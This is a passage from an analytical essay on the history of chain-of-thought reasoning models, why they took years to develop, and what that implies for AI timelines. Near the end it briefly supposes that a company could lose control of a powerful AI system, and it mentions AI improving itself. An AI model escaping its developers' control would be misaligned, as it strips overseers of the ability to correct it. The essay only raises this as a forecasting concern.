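Each round of R1-Zero's training used 512 questions. If all of them were this hard for each model, the weaker model would learn something from about 8 questions per round and the stronger model from about 417.

A fairly small improvement at each step can take a model from almost never solving a problem to solving it some of the time. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and every step must be right. A model that gets each step right 71% of the time solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 tries. At 89% per step, it succeeds about once in 10. Training could therefore seem to start working suddenly even though the base models had improved gradually. The RLHF Book lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* puts the minimum level needed for training to work at models from about 2024 onwards.

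The earliest experiments fit this explanation. STaR's loop could not start with GPT-2, and it helped GPT-J only a little on GSM8K. But DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model of November 2022 solved almost half of those problems before it went through the loop. In tests by Lightman and colleagues in May 2023, a simple vote among GPT-4's answers was right on most of the recent exam questions, so correct answers could not have been rare. So by 2023 at the latest, the leading companies had models that succeeded often enough on thousands of checkable problems.

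A narrower explanation is more plausible. The models of 2022 and 2023 could solve many problems in a few steps, but they may not have been able to write long chains of thought that stayed useful. Training on easy problems might not have taught them to, because checking and starting again helps little when a solution takes three steps. It helps more on harder problems, but only a stronger model solves those often enough to learn from them. GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, and the base model for R1-Zero solved 15.6%. Both rates are close to the once-in-10 case, although they are averages, and each model may never have solved many of the problems.

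DeepSeek's release dates also suggest that the base model was a reason for the delay. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month. R1-Zero's method worked much less well on a base model with 32 billion parameters. However, DeepSeek had already previewed a reasoning model in November, so it cannot have been waiting only for V3.

Model size was probably not the main limit. By 2025, researchers were getting good results from reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion parameters, probably in large part because of better pre-training text. Some of that text did not exist in 2022, because many worked answers written by chatbots have appeared on the web since then. Running R1-Zero's recipe on a base model from 2022 would help separate the effects of the model and the recipe.

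### Why a simple idea can take years

Three members of the o1 team, Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya and Hunter Lightman, discussed the work in an interview with Sequoia Capital after the release. Brown said OpenAI had been confident about the general direction but that the path was never clear. The project drew on years of research, much of which had failed. Lightman had spent most of his roughly two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and he and his colleagues had built several specialised systems for it.

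Lightman's view changed when, after a number of fixes, a model the team trained with the new method scored higher on mathematics tests than any of the specialised systems. Its chains of thought also looked different. When it got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong and went back to look for another approach. Lightman had waited a long time to see this and had come to doubt that a model that predicts one token at a time would ever do it.

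Brown remembered long discussions about how to get a model to recognise its mistakes and try other approaches. At some point the team decided to let the model think for longer, at least as a baseline for comparing cleverer methods, and it started doing both without anyone designing it to. According to Lightman, Brown kept asking why they didn't let the model think for longer. Each time they did, it got better, and Brown looked at them as if they should have tried it already.

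In this account, the main difficulty was finding out which idea deserved the effort. In 2022 and 2023, researchers could choose among verifiers, step labels, tree search and models that revise their answers, and most of these had shown encouraging results. DeepSeek spent time on tree search and process rewards before giving them up. People looking back from 2025 forget how many other approaches seemed as promising as the one that won.

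Small experiments were a poor guide to which method to pursue. A method that adds a few points to a weak model may add a great deal to a strong one, or nothing. A good method can also fail because of details in how it is set up. PPO needed tuning in DeepSeek's comparison, and a team that tried it in 2022 without that tuning could easily have concluded that reinforcement learning does little for reasoning. When a new method fails, researchers often can't tell whether the idea is wrong or the code has a bug.

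Scaling up adds engineering problems. Lightman said that researchers from universities are often surprised by how much of OpenAI's work is engineering. Brown compared o1 with the GPT series, where it was clear after GPT-2 and GPT-3 that more data and more chips would make models better, but it still took years to get to GPT-4. RLHF Book lists better tools and recipes among the reasons reinforcement learning works now, but it also lists two unsolved problems. A model's attempts can become so alike that comparing them teaches it little, and it is hard to work out which of thousands of tokens deserve credit for a right answer.

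Five other companies released reasoning models less than six months after o1 showed that the approach was worth a serious attempt. Their speed supports the o1 team's account of a struggle that ended in a breakthrough. The team did have reasons to tell the story that way, since they were promoting a new product and could not discuss its method in detail.

### Could anyone have afforded it?

For a company with a strong base model, reasoning training was cheap, according to DeepSeek's figures for R1 and the estimate for o1 in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. Even after o3, OpenAI and others had room to scale it up. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* calculated that if reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it could match the total computation of the largest training runs in perhaps a year.

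The low cost applies to the models and chips of 2024 and 2025. Training a weaker model would have cost more, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries needs 100 times as many attempts per success as one that succeeds once in 10. Very roughly, 100 times as many attempts would raise the cost of R1-Zero's run from $202,000 to $20 million. OpenAI or Google could have paid that in 2022, but it was a lot to spend on an idea that had never worked at that scale.

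Long chains of thought also need a model that can handle long texts. GPT-3 could handle 2,048 tokens, including the prompt, and most customers got 8,192 when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. R1-Zero's attempts could be at least four times as long as the 8,192-token limit. These limits would have held back a reasoning model in 2022, but they don't explain why nobody released a more modest one. R1-Zero's attempts were only hundreds of tokens long at first, and much of its improvement came before they got very long.

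The need for fast sampling was a more serious obstacle. It took so much computing power that neither Singh and colleagues nor Snell and colleagues used on-policy training, although both groups included researchers at Google DeepMind, whose parent company owned some of the world's largest data centres. The companies had enough chips for the experiment, so the constraint was probably internal budgets, since a research team had to persuade somebody to let it use the chips.

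### Were the laboratories busy with ChatGPT?

Research on reasoning continued to be published after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, even though its success gave every large AI company a reason to put people and chips into chat products. OpenAI published its study of step-by-step verification six months after ChatGPT's release, and Google DeepMind published work on models that learn from their own solutions in December 2023.

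Brown also told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI's leaders kept investing in the research despite early setbacks. This is the company's own account, and chat products may still have had priority for chips. OpenAI and Google have not published figures showing how they divided their resources. Most start-ups had no base model strong enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

A change in research fashion may have mattered more than the chat products. Brown recalled that deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by trial and error, was the most popular subject in the field from about 2015 to 2019. Many of its researchers wanted systems to learn from scratch and regarded human data as an impurity, although AlphaGo had started from human games. They paid little attention to models that predicted text. Then GPT-3 succeeded without reinforcement learning, and many of them lost faith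 in their subject and moved away from it. Reasoning models needed both reinforcement learning and text prediction, but for some years few researchers were equally committed to the two.

### The work that outsiders could not see

Lightman's two and a half years began in about the spring of 2022, only a few months after the paper by Wei and colleagues. OpenAI was therefore working on the problem for almost the whole period in which nothing seemed to be happening. Lightman and colleagues had even named this kind of training as the next step in work OpenAI published 16 months before o1.

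In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Sam Altman, press reports described an internal project called Q*. According to anonymous sources, a new model could solve primary-school mathematics problems, and some researchers considered this an important step. That level was not remarkable by itself, since published systems were solving more than 90% of GSM8K within weeks. If the reports were accurate, the excitement must have been about the method or how the results improved with more computation.

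Many people have assumed that Q* was an early version of o1. The interview with Sequoia Capital does not settle this. The hosts mentioned Q* twice, but the researchers talked only about the later code name, Strawberry. If the assumption is right, OpenAI took almost ten months to get from a promising internal result to o1-preview.

Secrecy explains why the progress looked so sudden from outside, but not why OpenAI itself needed more than two years. One of the other explanations must account for that delay.

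### Did chain of thought spread too slowly?

A separate dispute concerns the earlier delay, between the AI Dungeon players' discovery in 2020 and the Google paper of January 2022. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that chain-of-thought prompting took a few years to become known outside a small circle around the game, and that this gap "drastically slowed down progress". Once the technique was public, laboratories began to fine-tune models to use it. Conjecture welcomed the delay because it feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It used the example to argue that people with the same fear should not hurry to bring out the hidden abilities of existing models.

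Critics replied that the technique became popular when models became good enough to use it, around the time of PaLM. They argued that anyone who wanted a model to solve mathematics problems would have tried it, and that people inside the laboratories had already discussed it many times. They thought the delay did almost no harm.

Most of the evidence favours the critics, though Conjecture has a point about GPT-3. Ling and colleagues had trained a model to write out steps in 2017, and two more groups, Cobbe and colleagues and Nye and colleagues, did so in late 2021, so researchers did not depend on the players for the idea. The technique also helped older models less, and the large gains came only with PaLM and later versions of GPT-3. Still, as Matuschak observes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, GPT-3 had been public for over a year and a half before researchers showed how much more it could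 do.

The two sides also disagreed about whether a small advance early in a period of exponential growth has large consequences later, as Conjecture argued. Suppose that ability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 10% at once. Growth alone would have produced the same rise in log₂ 1.1 ≈ 0.14 years, or about 50 days. Every later level of ability then arrives about 50 days sooner, so the lead in time never grows. If somebody makes the same discovery a year later instead, ability jumps to the level it would have reached with the earlier discovery, and from then on the delay makes no difference. The delay has a lasting effect only if the earlier discovery would have sped up growth itself, for example by attracting investors sooner. That is possible, but hard to measure.

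The idea's slow spread cannot explain the delay after 2022, whoever is right about the years before. Every leading company knew about chain of thought by mid-2022, but customers did not get a model trained to use it until September 2024.

### What fits best, and what to expect next time

Weak base models and the time it took to find out what worked explain most of the delay. Weak base models account well for the period up to 2022 and for the small gains in early experiments. From early 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4, enough checkable problems and a team working on mathematics, yet it needed about another year and a half. Part of that time may have gone into building a better base model, but the team's account of failed systems and a late surprise suggests that much of it went into finding a method that worked. Cost made each attempt a harder decision, and secrecy hid the attempts from everyone else.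 The evidence is weakest for distraction by chat products.

The explanations lead to different expectations about the next important idea:

| Main cause of the delay | What it predicts for the next idea |
|---|---|
| Weak base models | It may already be in print as a disappointing result, and will start to work when somebody tries it on a stronger model. |
| Difficulty of finding what works | The first success may take years, but rivals will copy it within months. |
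| Cost | Cheap ideas will arrive quickly, and ideas that need very large experiments will wait for cheaper computation. |
| Busy laboratories | The delay will depend on company priorities, and will shrink as more companies have strong models. |
| Unpublished work | A company may already be well advanced with it, and the public will see little until the product is almost ready. |

If weak models were the main obstacle, the two methods DeepSeek gave up, tree search and step-by-step rewards, could become useful with a stronger base model and no new insight. Retrying them with such a model would be a way to check that prediction. If the hard part is finding what works, the delay depends more on how many serious experiments researchers can run, and anything that makes those experiments faster or cheaper should shorten it.

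## What does the case show about the time from idea to deployment?

OpenAI needed more than two years to find a method that worked, and rivals needed less than six months to follow. Both sides of the dispute about AI timelines can therefore cite chain of thought. The argument for a long wait has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Transformative AI needs at least one new idea that today's systems lack.
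2. New ideas in AI have taken a long time, often decades, to become mature technology.
3. Transformative AI is therefore probably far off.

The conclusion also assumes that the next idea will move at about the old speed, and that nobody is already well advanced with it.

Bouchard comes closest to making the whole argument. He allowed for an early discovery but still thought seven years was too short to turn it into a working system. Brooks gives the best-known case for the second premise. Neural networks go back to a 1943 model of a neuron, beat older methods of labelling images only in 2012, and took another decade to lead to today's language models. Brooks adds that the technologies that reshaped the world economy did so only after more than 50 years of large-scale use.

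Other people accept the first premise but don't draw the conclusion. In early 2025, Epoch AI expected AI to need further breakthroughs in long-term memory, autonomy, robotics and handling images and sound before it could do all valuable work. Some long forecasts don't use the argument at all. Epoch AI's *The case for multi decade AI timelines* gives about a 30% chance that AI will fully automate remote work within ten years, and relies mainly on trends, such as the growing cost of AI on long tasks.

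Chain of thought tests only the second premise. It cannot show whether another new idea is necessary.

### From 30 months to 116

The table gives the lag in months from six starting points to four end points. Each lag is the difference between two calendar months, so it can be off by almost a month.

| Starting point | o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | GPT-5 as the ChatGPT default (August 2025) | Half of OpenRouter tokens (November 2025) |
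|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016: adaptive computation time | 102 | 106 | 113 | 116 |
| May 2017: worked solutions in words | 88 | 92 | 99 | 102 |
| July 2020: AI Dungeon players | 50 | 54 | 61 | 64 |
| November 2021: the scratchpad | 34 | 38 | 45 | 48 |
| January 2022: chain-of-thought prompting | 32 | 36 | 43 | 46 |
| March 2022: STaR | 30 | 34 | 41 | 44 |

The lag from idea to deployment ranges from two and a half years to more than nine and a half, depending mostly on what counts as the original idea. Changing the starting point changes the lag by up to 72 months, while changing the end point changes it by at most 14.

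The start date depends on what counts as the idea. It is 2016 if the idea was to spend more computation on harder problems, whether or not that computation was in words. It is 2017 if the idea was to write the steps in language, even with a network built for one task. It is July 2020 if the idea was a discovery about large general models, and November 2021 if somebody had to have measured the benefit. It is January 2022 if the idea counts only from when other researchers became convinced, and March 2022 if prompting was only a preliminary and the real idea was to train a model on its own successful chains.

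The o1-preview end point marks the first sale, and the R1 end point marks when others could copy the method. In the GPT-5 column, a technology counts as deployed when ordinary users get it by default, although free users lost that default four months later. The OpenRouter column measures actual use, but by developers who switch models easily.

A fair comparison with older technologies has to count from the same kind of starting point. Brooks counts from the earliest ancestor, and the 18-year average in Edge runs from the first version of each algorithm, so neither is comparable with the 32 months from January 2022. Counted that way, chain of thought took seven to nine years to reach a product, which is still no more than half of 18. A stricter count could start with the reinforcement learning of 1992, which would give 32 years.

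Bouchard's limit is seven years (84 months) from when somebody finds the missing idea. o1-preview took longer than that if the count starts in 2016 or 2017, and much less if it starts from any later date in the table. So even in hindsight, people can disagree by years about when the discovery happened.

### Was it a new idea?

A sceptic can accept the shorter lags and still argue that reasoning training was only one of the frequent tweaks Brooks described. Epoch AI similarly described reasoning models as continuous with earlier innovations. If so, the speed at which reasoning training was deployed is no guide to how quickly an idea that replaced the language model would be deployed.

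However, by the same standard, most of the ideas in Brooks's history would also count as minor, since they built on earlier work too. Deep networks, for example, were larger versions of existing networks. Reasoning training was also not an easy tweak. Epoch AI notes that researchers had long suspected reinforcement learning could be the key to better reasoning in language models, but attempts with tree search brought only modest gains.

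Astral Codex Ten improves the question by asking how much of a new paradigm AI needs. It pictures AI methods as an evolutionary tree and asks where the branch leading to AGI splits from the one leading to today's chatbots. By its account, the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AGI to use deep learning but not language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. If either is right, the branches split well before 2022, and chain of thought is a weak precedent. Chain of thought is a much better precedent if the missing piece is another kind of training for existing models.

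The pace of AI progress also suggests that reasoning training had a moderate effect. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used measurements by METR, an organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI can complete half the time. That length had historically doubled about every 210 days, but in 2025 it doubled about every 135. Over a year, the older rate multiplies it by about 3.3 and the newer one by about 6.5. Greenblatt had thought the length might rise much faster as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, but saw no very large jumps. Other improvements also contributed to the 2025 rate, so reasoning training may account for only part of the increase.

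### One case, chosen because it worked

People study the history of chain of thought because it succeeded, and less successful related ideas get less attention. Adaptive computation inside the network also dates from 2016, but took much longer to come close to use in a product. Several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba and xLSTM, have matched it without clearly beating it, according to a commenter on *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, a post about a possible sudden leap to brain-like AI.

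Recent ideas also make lags look shorter than they are, because the slow ones have not reached a product yet. Suppose researchers published ten good ideas in January 2022, which will take 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 years to reach a product. The average lag is 11 years. By December 2026, only the two fastest have reached a product, and their average lag is 3 years.

How the case was picked also determines how much anyone can learn from it. As another invented example, a forecaster thinks two views equally likely. On the "slow" view, 10% of good ideas reach a product within three years, and on the "fast" view 50% do. If an idea picked at random takes less than three years, the probability of the fast view rises to

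0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83%.

But suppose the forecaster looked through 20 ideas and picked the quickest. If the slow view is right, the chance that at least one of the 20 takes less than three years is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the fast view is right, it is almost 100%. So finding one raises the probability of the fast view only to about 53%. Choosing chain of thought as the case resembles this second method more than the first.

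The evidence for long lags has the same weakness, since Brooks and Wissner-Gross also chose their cases. A single good counterexample can do more to weaken Bouchard's claim that quick development is extremely unlikely than Brooks's claim, which is about what usually happens and so allows for exceptions.

Another reply is that the average lag may be the wrong number to use. In the first example, the wait for transformative AI is 2 years if any one of the ten ideas would be enough, because only the quickest matters, and 20 years if all ten are needed. Epoch AI's list of missing breakthroughs seems to be a list of things that are all required. If so, the wait would depend on the slowest, perhaps robotics. Someone who thinks several approaches could each lead to AGI should give more weight to quick successes.

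### No factories to build

OpenAI could release o1-preview to existing ChatGPT users and run it in existing data centres. Earlier technologies lacked these advantages. An IMF article (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power raised British productivity only after 1830, and by less than people had believed. Steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy, and using steam meant moving workers into factories. *Big tech transitions are slow* (Roots of Progress, 2024) describes a similar course for other inventions, whose early versions had to become more powerful and reliable before people redesigned whole systems around them.

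Software can also be slow to spread. Brooks points out that work on the Linux operating system began in 1991 and that Microsoft adopted it only in 2012, although a copy costs nothing to make. Switching to Linux meant replacing the system a company's other programs ran on, whereas a reasoning model fitted into the same chat window or programming interface as the model before it.

Existing infrastructure is still a reason to expect the next idea to spread quickly too, provided it can use the same chips and reach customers in the same way. Computing power has also become cheaper. Another comment on *Foom and doom 1* estimated the price of a training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime at $200,000, and predicted that it would fall to about $30,000 within five years. Many groups could afford such a run to test an unusual idea, though one run is rarely enough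 to get a method working.

The case tells us least about how long physical machines take to deploy. Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway near Munich in 1987. Almost 40 years later, the market leader, Waymo, has permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, which is few compared with the city's other cars. If transformative AI has to include robots that do physical work, somebody must build and maintain them, and the history of o1 doesn't show how long that takes.

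A new approach may also need a long period of improvement before it is worth selling. *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* expects brain-like AI to need very little improvement. Once such an AI does anything impressive that language models cannot, the paper expects it to take up to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at essentially everything. A critic replied that a weaker version would come first, probably combined with language models, and that early versions might need 1,000 times as much computation as later ones. The critic added that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet building one took many years. Reasoning models fit the critic's account better. Their basic recipe is short, but early versions such as STaR brought small gains on mathematics, and the first product grew out of an existing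 language model.

### Deployed but not mature

All four end points in the table come early in a technology's life. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about his 2025 essay with Kapoor, Narayanan divides the path from invention to wide effects into four stages. The last column below applies these stages to reasoning models.

| Stage | Narayanan's example | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
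| Methods and capabilities | Language models | Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | o1-preview and later coding agents |
| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Programmers who move their work to reasoning models |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Companies that reorganise their work around them |

The o1-preview and R1 columns end at the second stage, the other two reach at most the third, and nobody can yet fill in a column for adaptation.

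Narayanan and Kapoor sum up the difference as "deployment is not diffusion" in a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, but what matters is how many use it, for how long and for what. Their main example is the tiny share of ChatGPT users who chose a reasoning model before GPT-5. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which 11% of doctors in 2023 and 12% in 2024 used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The survey predates most use of reasoning models, but it shows that use can barely grow in a year even in a profession that already has access.

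Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that the remaining obstacles lie mostly outside the software. People have to learn new habits, and organisations have to agree on new rules. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the last century, despite its obvious drawbacks. AI also tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient, so the slow parts stay slow. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI adoption only feels faster than internet adoption did. Someone who wanted to go online in the 1990s often waited years for an affordable computer and a good connection, and learned gradually. A new AI feature arrives all at once, so people have to decide immediately whether to use it, and most of the time they decide not to.

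Estimates of how long AI will take to spread vary. Interconnects' *When will average people feel AIs* places AI in the first five years of a 50-year process. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* says electricity arguably took up to 40 years to spread, but predicts that AI will be quicker.

This objection limits what the case can show about the economy more than any of the others, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow economic effects however fast AI's abilities advance. The short time from paper to product still matters for forecasting when a company could use a powerful system for its own research, or lose control of it. Either could happen long before most businesses had adopted the system, so the important date for these forecasts is when the first system works.

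A more ambitious reply is that a system able to do a person's entire job would need little reorganisation, since an employer could put it into an existing role. Reasoning models were not such a system in 2024, so we can't tell from their slow uptake among ordinary users whether the reply is right. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that laws, liability and slow institutions would still hinder the adoption of such a system.

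Slow adoption could also slow research. Second Thoughts explains that self-driving cars took so long partly because developers needed data from the road to train each new version, and considers whether AI in general will have to wait for similar real-world data. Reasoning models did not have to wait, because a computer could check their answers to practice problems. A computer could not do this for an idea whose success shows only in hospitals or on building sites.

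### How often do such ideas arrive?

The total wait for a product is the time until somebody has the idea plus the time from idea to deployment. Chain of thought is evidence only about the second part. If important enough ideas came along only once in 50 years, the total wait would usually be long even with quick deployment.

Astral Codex Ten estimates the time until the next idea with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the future wait will probably be about as long as the time already elapsed. In its usual form, if the last idea of a given size came *t* years ago, the chance that another comes within *s* years is

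*s* / (*t* + *s*).

The transformer is nine years old, so this gives a 50% chance of something comparable within nine years and a 25% chance within three. The essay dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 50% chance of something comparable to it within 16 years and a 25% chance within just over five.

Adding the lag shows how much it matters. The chance that a product based on a transformer-sized idea exists ten years from now depends on the lag as follows:

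| Lag from idea to product | Chance of a product within ten years |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 0% |
| 5 years | 36% |
| 3 years | 44% |
| None | 53% |

With a three-year lag, for example, the idea has to arrive within seven years, so the forecast is 7 / (9 + 7), or about 44%. Cutting the lag from ten years to three raises the forecast from zero to 44%, but removing the last three years adds only nine points. Once the lag is down to three years, the forecast depends almost entirely on how often ideas arrive.

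The rule is rough because it uses a single interval and depends heavily on the choice of landmark. If the next idea only has to be as large as reasoning training, which Astral Codex Ten dates to 2024, *t* is 2 and the chance with a three-year lag rises to 78%. The rule also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized idea is more than 27 years away.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers may be unusually bad at finding new paradigms. A commenter on *Foom and doom 1* saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years if language models fall short, because neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its central algorithm. Another commenter replied that affordable computing power was a compelling reason, but thought that this and growing investment alone justified at most about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. Astral Codex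 Ten accepts that researchers may already have found the easiest ideas, but argues that their number has grown fast enough to compensate.

The essay also predicts that if language models stop improving, companies will try out existing proposals and find a replacement after a few months of confusion. The history of o1 partly supports this. A large company did make published ideas work, but it took years rather than months.

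### Does AI-assisted research change the estimate?

AI now contributes to research in ways it did not when OpenAI built o1. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results from ten days in November. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they include proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems. A 16-year-old student produced some other results with AI tools run from a laptop. People still chose the questions, supplied the first strategies and worked out what the results meant.

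AI help with coding could shorten the lag, but only the part spent on coding. Suppose, for illustration, that the 32 months before o1-preview consisted of 12 months of writing and fixing code, 12 of waiting for experiments and 8 of waiting for a better base model. AI that made the coding five times as fast would cut the total to 22.4 months, or 30% less. Even instant coding would leave 20 months. To save more, AI would have to reduce the number of experiments by choosing better ones, and the o1 team's account suggests that choosing which experiments to run was the hard part.

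The mathematical results are encouraging but indirect evidence about that, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a new training method takes an expensive run, and small trials can be misleading. But each run ends in a score, so a model could in principle learn to predict which methods will work, given enough examples.

Forecasters' changes of mind are a poor guide to the size of the effect. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, expected dates for AGI moved closer after o1 and o3, and scepticism followed in 2025. The article describes the underlying progress during these swings as gradual and steady. In early 2026, many experts suddenly began to predict that AI would soon drive its own rapid improvement.

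AI that does research could affect how often ideas arrive as well as how fast they spread. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists new paradigms and self-improvement as separate routes from AGI to superintelligence, but a system that could find new paradigms would combine the two. Even before AGI, the first premise would become a weaker reason to expect a long wait, because existing models could help find what they lack, though they would probably have to match good human researchers first. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI was nowhere near improving itself in this way, and that outside obstacles would limit the effects even if it did. They also conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself.
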